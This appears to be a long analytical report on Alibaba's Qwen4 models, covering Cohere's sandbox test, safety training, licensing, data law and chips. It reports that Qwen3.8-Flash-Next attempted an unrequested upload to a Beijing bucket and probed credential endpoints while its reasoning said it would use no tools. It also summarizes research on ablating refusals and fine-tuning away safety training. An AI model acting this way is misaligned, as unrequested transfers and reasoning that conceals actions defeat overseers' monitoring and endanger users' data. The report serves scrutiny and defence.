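Three weeks before Qwen4-Max came out, Cohere, a Canadian competitor that sells AI models to businesses and governments, reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a downloadable Alibaba model whose attention design the company later used in Qwen4-Max. Cohere did not test Qwen4-Max.

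### What happened in Cohere's sandbox

Cohere described the test on October 26 in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. The test used CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work, and took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The model's task was to write a rule that detects when someone downloads a malicious script and then runs it.

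*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read the network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a bucket (a named storage space) on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

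Nothing left the sandbox. The upload contained only a fixed test string, without the file list or the network settings, according to *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026).

Cohere saw this behavior in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts.

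That estimate is shaky. If Cohere saw one upload in 100,000 calls, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 18,000 to one in 4 million. Ten million actions would then bring anywhere from two or three attempts to more than 500. The estimate also assumes that ordinary work triggers the behavior as often as Cohere's tests did, but most agents never work on detecting malicious downloads.

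#### The follow-up tests

Cohere looked for a trigger by giving the model the start of its own command and having it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of these completions, the model used an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to get credentials, though its sandbox contained none.

Cohere then added an option that saves a download to disk. The share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Much of this 46-fold rise in watchlist addresses is to be expected, because a command that saves a download needs an address to download from. If both shares are of all completions, then among completions with an address, the share with one on the watchlist doubled, from about an eighth to a quarter.

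As Franzen points out, these tests measured how the model responded to deliberate cues, so they can't show how often it would do such things unprompted.

### Explanations for the upload

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. The second explanation is more likely. Developers train agents on simulated computers, where scripts may routinely send files to the developer's own storage. A model trained on many records of this could occasionally do the same. This explanation fits the rarity of the behavior and the harmless test string. Many critics on X made a similar point, saying that nobody would find it sinister if an American model tried to send data to Amazon's cloud storage.

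Some security specialists thought the model was testing its detection rule. An analyst may well run a harmless version of an attack to see what traces it leaves in the logs. But the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by running a script, and the model attempted an upload. It also had no need for a server outside the sandbox.

There is little evidence for a deliberate scheme to collect data. VentureBeat, the news site Franzen writes for, sent a request to the bucket's address and got a reply that no such bucket existed. Someone could have deleted it after Cohere's test, but Cohere has not established who controlled it, or whether anyone did.

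Even an accidental transmission could do harm. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026) notes that a stranger could claim the unused address and might then receive whatever a model sends there. The same article counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, though nobody knows how many would behave this way.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most disturbed that the model's reasoning gave no hint of what it was about to do, according to 林 (2026), in *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮*. His concern is valid whatever the cause was, because a company that checked only the written reasoning would have missed the upload. Allowing connections only to approved addresses would have stopped it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security advice, recommends such limits for agents, along with narrow permissions and human oversight of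 important actions.

#### Cohere's interests and Alibaba's silence

Cohere competes with Alibaba for business customers, sells a private service for running models, and promoted its own security practices in the same post. In June its chief executive had warned that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026).

This doesn't make the finding false, and Cohere released the record of the run, the exact tokens and a script so that others could check it. The bigger problem is that Cohere published no equivalent results for its own models or for Llama, DeepSeek or Kimi, so readers can't tell whether Qwen is worse than its rivals.

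The German site KIberblick reported that Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27, and that the model had been downloaded more than three million times. Franzen describes no repeat of the finding other than Cohere's own. Owen (2026) wrote in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters* that the cause was still unknown in mid-November.

The finding provides little evidence about Qwen4-Max, because this kind of behavior comes from training and can differ greatly between models with the same architecture. Qwen4-Max could behave the same way if Alibaba trained both models on the same faulty records, but outsiders don't know whether Alibaba did. Running Cohere's test on Qwen4-Max would be a sensible next step.

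### The safeguards Alibaba announced

At the launch on November 16, Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to build cyberattack skills and kept data for defensive tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, Stan reported. Alibaba also described additional safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Developers filter training data before the model learns from it, typically by having software score each document and remove those above some level of risk. This leaves the model less dangerous material to learn from. Refusal training comes later, when the developer shows the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them, but it does not remove the dangerous knowledge the model has already learned.

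#### Evidence for filtering

*Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), the best-known test of filtering, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of that subject and left their performance on everything else about the same. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, which is a serious limitation for an agent that can search the web, or for any model that accepts a million tokens of documents.

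Filtering probably works less well for cyberattacks than for biology. Dangerous biology is specialised, so a developer can remove much of it without making the model worse at other things. Attacking software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Alibaba worked hard to improve. Finding a flaw is also the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-Max con 2,4 billones de parámetros* (Maldonado, 2026) describes the aim as removing offensive capabilities, but a model that is good at the defensive work Alibaba kept will still have some of them.

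#### Evidence for refusal training

Refusal training stops many direct requests, but it is easy to undo. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, including several from Qwen. They found that each model had a single pattern of internal activity that controlled refusals. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their ability on other tasks.

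Users of Qwen4-Max can't do this because they don't have the weights, but they can still try to get around refusals with carefully worded prompts. Closed models are also vulnerable if the provider lets customers retrain them. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Both methods are therefore worth using, and they guard against different failures. Filtering would matter more if Alibaba released the weights, and refusal training is more useful for a model that stays on the company's own servers.

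### What Alibaba has published about the results

Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) includes two results that Alibaba gave to Reuters. Qwen4-Max scored 14.7% on a test of writing secure code, up from 8% for the previous model. In internal evaluations, Alibaba found no evidence that Qwen4-Max could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Reuters did not independently verify either result.

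The first result is a large relative improvement, but the score is still low. If the score is the share of tasks in which the model wrote secure code, Qwen4-Max failed about 85% of them. The test measures whether a well-meaning programmer gets safe code, not whether the model can be misused, so the result isn't evidence that the data filter worked.

The second result, on misuse, is hard to judge without knowing how Alibaba tested for it. Suppose it gave a difficult task to 20 people with the model and 20 without. If 50% of those with the model succeeded and 25% of those without, the model would have doubled the success rate, yet the difference would be only about 1.7 standard errors. Alibaba could truthfully have reported no significant effect. The same statement would be far more reassuring if it came from a trial with several hundred people.

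#### A system card and risk thresholds

Developers often put such details in a system card, a report on a model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Some also set risk thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger protections. Radar Digital's report on the launch mentions neither for Qwen4-Max. That doesn't prove Alibaba has neither, but a customer who relied on the launch coverage would have only the two results above.

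Anthropic and OpenAI disclose much more. Both publish system cards with their major models, as well as frameworks that set capability thresholds. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and explained why in the system card.

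These documents also come from the developers themselves, but they show their methods, so outsiders can challenge them. Readers of Anthropic's card can question whether the groups were large enough, which they can't do with Alibaba's one-sentence result.

Like Alibaba, many Chinese developers say little about safety testing. Radar Digital cites a SemiAnalysis survey of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 of the releases (3.6%) had published safety results, and only nine had them by the day the model became available. The survey counted only published results, so some companies may have run tests without reporting them.

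Alibaba has also disclosed little about its data in the past. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which covers the older Qwen3, scores the company zero on explaining how it acquired its training data. Outsiders can't check what Alibaba removed from the data unless they know what it originally contained.

#### Tests by outsiders

Radar Digital doesn't report any safety test of Qwen4-Max by a government institute or an independent group. The outside tests by Artificial Analysis, Vals AI and SuperCLUE mostly measured ability. SuperCLUE's score for avoiding invented facts comes closest to a safety measure, but it covers unintentional errors and doesn't test whether the model would help with weapons or attacks.

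In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, before release, with the developers' cooperation. An institute can also test a model without its developer's help. In September 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when the institute used a common method for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

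Unless Alibaba gave it special access, an institute could test Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's service. It could measure how often the model refuses requests, but it could not retrain the model to remove those refusals and see what it can answer, which is the most direct way to test whether filtering worked.

### What a cloud-only model lets Alibaba do

Anyone who has downloaded Flash-Next can keep using it whatever Alibaba does. Qwen4-Max runs only on servers that Alibaba controls, so the company can scan requests and answers, compare activity across accounts and block users. It can also change the model or withdraw it from everyone at once.

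Scanning a model's inputs and outputs can work much better than refusal training alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic added separate programs to do this. In automated tests, the share of attempts that got past the safeguards fell from 86% to 4.4%, though the checks needed about 24% more computation. Radar Digital's article mentions no such programs for Qwen4-Max, only safeguards that are part of its training.

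Comparing accounts can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. Anthropic told US senators in June that almost 25,000 accounts linked to the Qwen lab had collected answers from its Claude models to train another model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. This allegedly happened from April 22 to June 5. If the 28 million responses were spread evenly, each account received about 25 a day, no more than an ordinary user might receive. Whether or not the allegation is right, only the company running the service could have noticed such a pattern.

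Alibaba has limited control over Qwen4-Max when it works as an agent. The model writes commands on Alibaba's servers, but the customer's software often runs them on the customer's machines. If Qwen4-Max attempted an upload like the one Cohere saw, the customer would be in the best position to block it.

### Where customers' data goes

Every prompt and document a user gives Qwen4-Max goes to Alibaba's servers in normal use, whereas an upload from Flash-Next to Alibaba's cloud would be a malfunction. A foreign company deciding whether to use Qwen4-Max should therefore care much more about what Alibaba does with ordinary requests than about Cohere's finding.

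Encryption solves only part of the problem. Providers can encrypt data in transit and on disk, but a model normally has to process it unencrypted in memory (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data during processing, can close this gap. Cohere sells a service based on it, which adds to the company's commercial interest in this debate.

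Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max in several regions, so a customer may be able to keep processing out of mainland China. But China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a company based in China may find it hard to refuse a request for data even if the server is in Singapore. Europeans who use American providers face a similar issue, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that those providers store abroad.

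Remote access to data can cause legal trouble even if no government requests the data. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for failing to show that Europeans' data was properly protected when staff in China accessed it remotely. A European company that sends customer records to Qwen4-Max would need to know whether Alibaba's engineers in China can see them. It should also ask how long Alibaba keeps logs and cached text, and whether it uses them for training.

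Some customers will decide whether to use Qwen on political grounds. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military operations. Alibaba called the claims completely false, according to the Taipei Times (2025). 林 reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has also asked civilian federal agencies to keep DeepSeek's models off their purchasing lists. That request didn't cover Qwen, but a company that sells to the US government might reasonably expect questions about any Chinese model it uses.

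## November 16 to December 4, 2026: a closed flagship and a small open model

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16 without publishing its weights, and promised smaller Qwen4 models that anyone could download. It released the first of these, Qwen4-35B-A3B, 18 days later.

### Why the flagship stayed closed

Alibaba has not given a reason for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. According to PyTorchKR, its launch post doesn't mention releasing the Max weights. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports only that the model is not open and that smaller versions would come soon.

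Whether the decision broke with earlier flagships, as Stan wrote, depends on what counts as a flagship. Within the Max line, Qwen3.8-Max was the only open model, and Alibaba kept even that model's September update closed. But until Qwen3-Max came out in September 2025, the largest general-purpose Qwen3 model was Qwen3-235B-A22B, which anyone could download. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* says that Alibaba's top models had been closed since late 2025, so Qwen4-Max looks more like a return to that policy after one exception.

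The same newsletter article attributed the policy to money, and that explanation fits Qwen4-Max too. In August, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of revenue from major users of the open Qwen3.8-Max. 凤凰网 explains that until then, developers paid Alibaba to run its open models on its cloud, but mostly paid nothing to run them in their own data centers. The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026) described the plan as a new way to make money from open weights. Keeping the weights closed is simpler, because every customer then has to pay Alibaba and no other cloud company can offer the same model for less.

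Three days after the launch, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, repeated the company's target of $100 billion a year in cloud revenue from outside customers by its 2031 financial year, with a profit margin above 20%, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里CEO吴泳铭：正使用自研芯片训练下一款新模型* (2026). He did not link that target to the closed weights.

Safety is another possible motive, since nobody can strip the safeguards from a model they can't download. Stan's article covers the launch's safety measures and Cohere's finding about Flash-Next, but doesn't present either as the reason for closing the weights.

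European regulation is a less likely reason. The AI Act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. With 71 billion active parameters, Qwen4-Max would exceed that threshold after about 23.5 trillion training tokens, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3-Max. So opening the weights would probably not have reduced Alibaba's paperwork in Europe.

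### What other Chinese developers do

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July. A company that earns more than $20 million a year from selling access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot, which can take a share of up to 30%, 凤凰网 reported. If that share applied to all sales, a cloud company with $30 million in revenue from Kimi K3 could owe Moonshot $9 million. Artificial Analysis classifies the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight too.

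Tencent released the weights of two models in the same week that Alibaba kept its flagship closed. TechNode reported the release of Hy4 flash on November 19 and, a day later, that of Hy4, which also has a million-token window. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MiniMax had announced plans to open a new model in August, in the same week that Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8-Max.

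Of the large developers, DeepSeek has released its models on the most permissive terms. It released R1 in January 2025 and later V3.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and requires no share of revenue. Its V4 models appear to be open as well, since Alibaba measured bits per byte on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which is hard to do without the weights. DeepSeek can't easily run the same test on Qwen4-Max, whose weights are closed.

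Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4 tied on SuperCLUE's tests in Chinese, so customers that must keep data on their own servers can use Kimi K3.1 Pro or Hy4 and get similar quality. Few customers own enough hardware to run such large models. Those that don't can still benefit from open weights, because several cloud companies can compete to host the same model.

### Qwen4-35B-A3B

智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that many developers had hoped for a Qwen4 model with 27 billion parameters. The previous model of that size, Qwen3.8-27B, was dense and had a reputation as the best in its class. Alibaba instead released a mixture-of-experts model under Apache 2.0, which has no revenue thresholds, unlike the licence for the Qwen3.8-Max weights.

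The model's main body has about 35 billion parameters. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 3.8 billion are active per token, which the "A3B" in the name rounds down. N-gram embeddings add 20.5 billion parameters and the multi-token prediction module adds another 2 billion, so Hugging Face, which hosts the download, lists the model at 57 billion. The context window is a million tokens.

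Each token goes through 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. These figures are enough to estimate how big an expert is. Let E be the size of one expert, added up over all layers, and R the size of everything else in the main body. If the shared expert is as large as the others, then

R + 257E = 35 billion

R + 9E = 3.8 billion

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 248E = 31.2 billion, so E is about 126 million and R about 2.7 billion. The nine experts active for each token therefore have only 1.1 billion parameters in total. Most of the active parameters are in parts that every token passes through, such as the attention and Gated DeltaNet layers. This is why the small model uses 11% of its main body for each token, while Qwen4-Max uses 3%.

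#### Results

Alibaba published scores on 12 benchmarks. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten of them and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six. Flash-Next is more than three times as large, so an even split is a good result for the smaller model. The margins vary a lot:

| Test | Subject | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical reasoning | 47.4 | 34.8 |
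| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Changes to real software | 16.1 | 27.1 |

Flash-Next also did better on Terminal-Bench 4.1, on a test of professional agents and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

The small model's DeepSWE score is five points above the 56.6 that Alibaba reported in August for Qwen3.8-Max, its flagship at the time, on the same version of the test. Qwen3.8-Max has 25 times as many active parameters. The higher score is weak evidence that the small model writes better software, because the small model is far behind even Flash-Next on FrontierCode. Perhaps Alibaba's newer training resembles DeepSWE's tasks more closely.

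Artificial Analysis gave Qwen4-35B-A3B 25 points on the Intelligence Index at the highest reasoning level, compared with 20 for Qwen3.8-27B, 34 for the September update of Qwen3.8-Max and 43 for Qwen4-Max. It also scored five points more than Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size that the American company Thinking Machines Lab had released on November 21. A five-point lead is probably real. 智东西 calls 25 the highest score for any model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Counting the lookup table would put Flash-Next above that limit, at 176 billion, which complicates the comparison.

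The biggest change was in cost. An average task on the index cost $0.55 with the small open model, about a sixth of what it cost with Qwen3.8-27B. The older model therefore cost around $3.30 per task, about as much as Qwen4-Max, which scores more than twice as high.

The new small model is still not as cheap to run as its token prices suggest. In China, Alibaba charges 0.4 yuan per million input tokens, 0.02 yuan for cached input and 2.4 yuan for output. Input costs about a twenty-fifth as much as on Qwen4-Max, and output about a twelfth. If both models used the same number of tokens, and prices abroad had the same ratios, a task would cost about $0.15 with the small model. The actual cost is $0.55, which suggests that the small model uses three to four times as many tokens.

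### How much fits on a home computer

Developers normally publish a model's weights with 16 bits per parameter. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, so the model needs less memory but loses some accuracy, especially below four bits. Alibaba released an 8-bit version along with the full one, and the software company Unsloth made smaller ones.

These figures exclude the lookup table, which can stay on disk, and the optional prediction module. The first two rows are calculations, and the others use Unsloth's figures. The last column adds about 22 GB for a full context window, based on the earlier estimate of the cache and index keys.

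| Bits per parameter | Memory for the model | With a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70 GB | 92 GB |
| 8 | 35 GB | 57 GB |
| about 4 | 20.5–24.7 GB | 43–47 GB |
| about 3 | 18 GB | 40 GB |

The 3-bit version also needs 20 GB of disk space. 智东西 notes that a Mac mini with 24 GB of memory meets these requirements. Each token of context takes up about 21 kilobytes. If the operating system and other programs used 4 GB, the remaining 2 GB would hold about 95,000 tokens, or nearly one novel. Using the whole context window would require a machine with at least 48 GB of memory.

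A graphics card with 24 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's RTX 3090, could hold the smallest 4-bit version and a context of about 165,000 tokens. Consistent with this estimate, one developer ran the model on a single RTX 3090 at 123.3 tokens per second but added a second card for a context of 200,000 tokens, and the speed fell to 84.8.

That is fast for such a long context, though it doesn't prove that the sparse attention was helping. Each token took 3.7 milliseconds longer than before. An RTX 3090 can read about 936 GB of memory per second, so reading the entire 4.1 GB cache for every token would have added nearly the same amount, about 4.4 milliseconds. The second card may also have slowed the model down. These speeds are for writing only, and a home user would first have to wait for the model to read the 200,000 tokens.

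### What outsiders can learn about Qwen4-Max

Anyone with the small model can now inspect the layers, gates and indexer settings of a finished Qwen4 model. The most useful experiment would test whether the small model's accuracy also collapses beyond 256,000 tokens, as Flash-Next's did. Researchers can plant facts at different depths in a long text, record which blocks each attention layer selects, and compare them with the blocks that full attention would have weighted most. That would show whether a wrong answer comes from skipping the relevant passage or from reasoning poorly about it.

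They can also switch off the n-gram table to see which abilities get worse, or repeat Cohere's test to find out whether the attempted upload was specific to Flash-Next. Alibaba hasn't said whether it applied its new data filter to the small model. If it did, they could test how well the filter worked by removing the model's refusals and then asking it about attacks.

None of this measures the flagship directly. Qwen4-Max has about 69 times as many parameters in its main body as the small model and 19 times as many active ones, and Alibaba could have chosen a different block size or let each layer read more blocks. The flagship may find a clause at 800,000 tokens that the small model misses. A flaw in both Flash-Next and Qwen4-35B-A3B would be a stronger warning, because it would be more likely to come from the shared design.

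The amount and content of Qwen4-Max's training data also remain unknown, as do its long-context scores and the details of its safety training.

Alibaba has good reasons to keep supplying such models. By September, developers had downloaded Qwen models 3 billion times and built 300,000 other models from them, according to 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026). Le Recul gives 113,000 derived models, so the two sources must count differently. A developer who starts with a free Qwen model at home may later pay to use the larger one.

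### T-Head's chips

Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-35B-A3B on servers with Zhenwu chips, which its subsidiary T-Head designs. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers can't count on buying as many Nvidia chips as they want.

Alibaba had prepared for this before the launch. In September it said that Qwen3.8 had adapted SGLang to a T-Head chip that was new to it. This raised Flash-Next's output on that chip by 96%, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展* (2026). Since Flash-Next has the Qwen4 design, some of that work probably carried over.

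It is less clear whether T-Head's chips also run Qwen4-Max. On November 19 Wu said that Bailian, Alibaba's model platform, was serving models on Chinese-made chips, but the reports of his remarks don't name the models. According to a December notice on the financial site 东方财富网, a Zhenwu "supernode", a group of chips linked closely enough to work as one machine, has run a model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Both Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max are that large, so the model may not have been Qwen4-Max. The notice shows that the hardware could hold the flagship, but not whether Alibaba uses it to handle customers' requests.

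#### Which chips trained it

Serving a model is easier than training one. A copy that answers requests needs only a small group of chips, and if a chip fails, another group can take over. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and one failure can stop them all.

Alibaba has not disclosed which chips it used to train Qwen4-Max. In the same call with analysts, Wu said that T-Head's chips were training the next Qwen model, as TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reported. He was talking about training in progress, and Qwen4-Max was already finished, but headlines about a "next-generation" Qwen three days after the launch could easily give the impression that he meant Qwen4-Max. Alibaba plans for later versions, such as Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, to have 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

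Alibaba can't have trained Qwen4 on T-Head's most powerful chip, the Zhenwu V900. Qwen4 was already in training in September 2026, and the V900 enters mass production only in the first quarter of 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). Alibaba may have used the older M890, which came out in May, or Nvidia's chips, or both.

The V900 could make a model like Qwen4-Max easier to serve. Each chip has 216 GB of memory, so 12 could hold the model's main body at one byte per parameter, or six at half a byte. The users' caches would need additional memory. Alibaba says the V900 is three times as powerful as the M890 and that a single cluster can contain up to 500,000 V900s.
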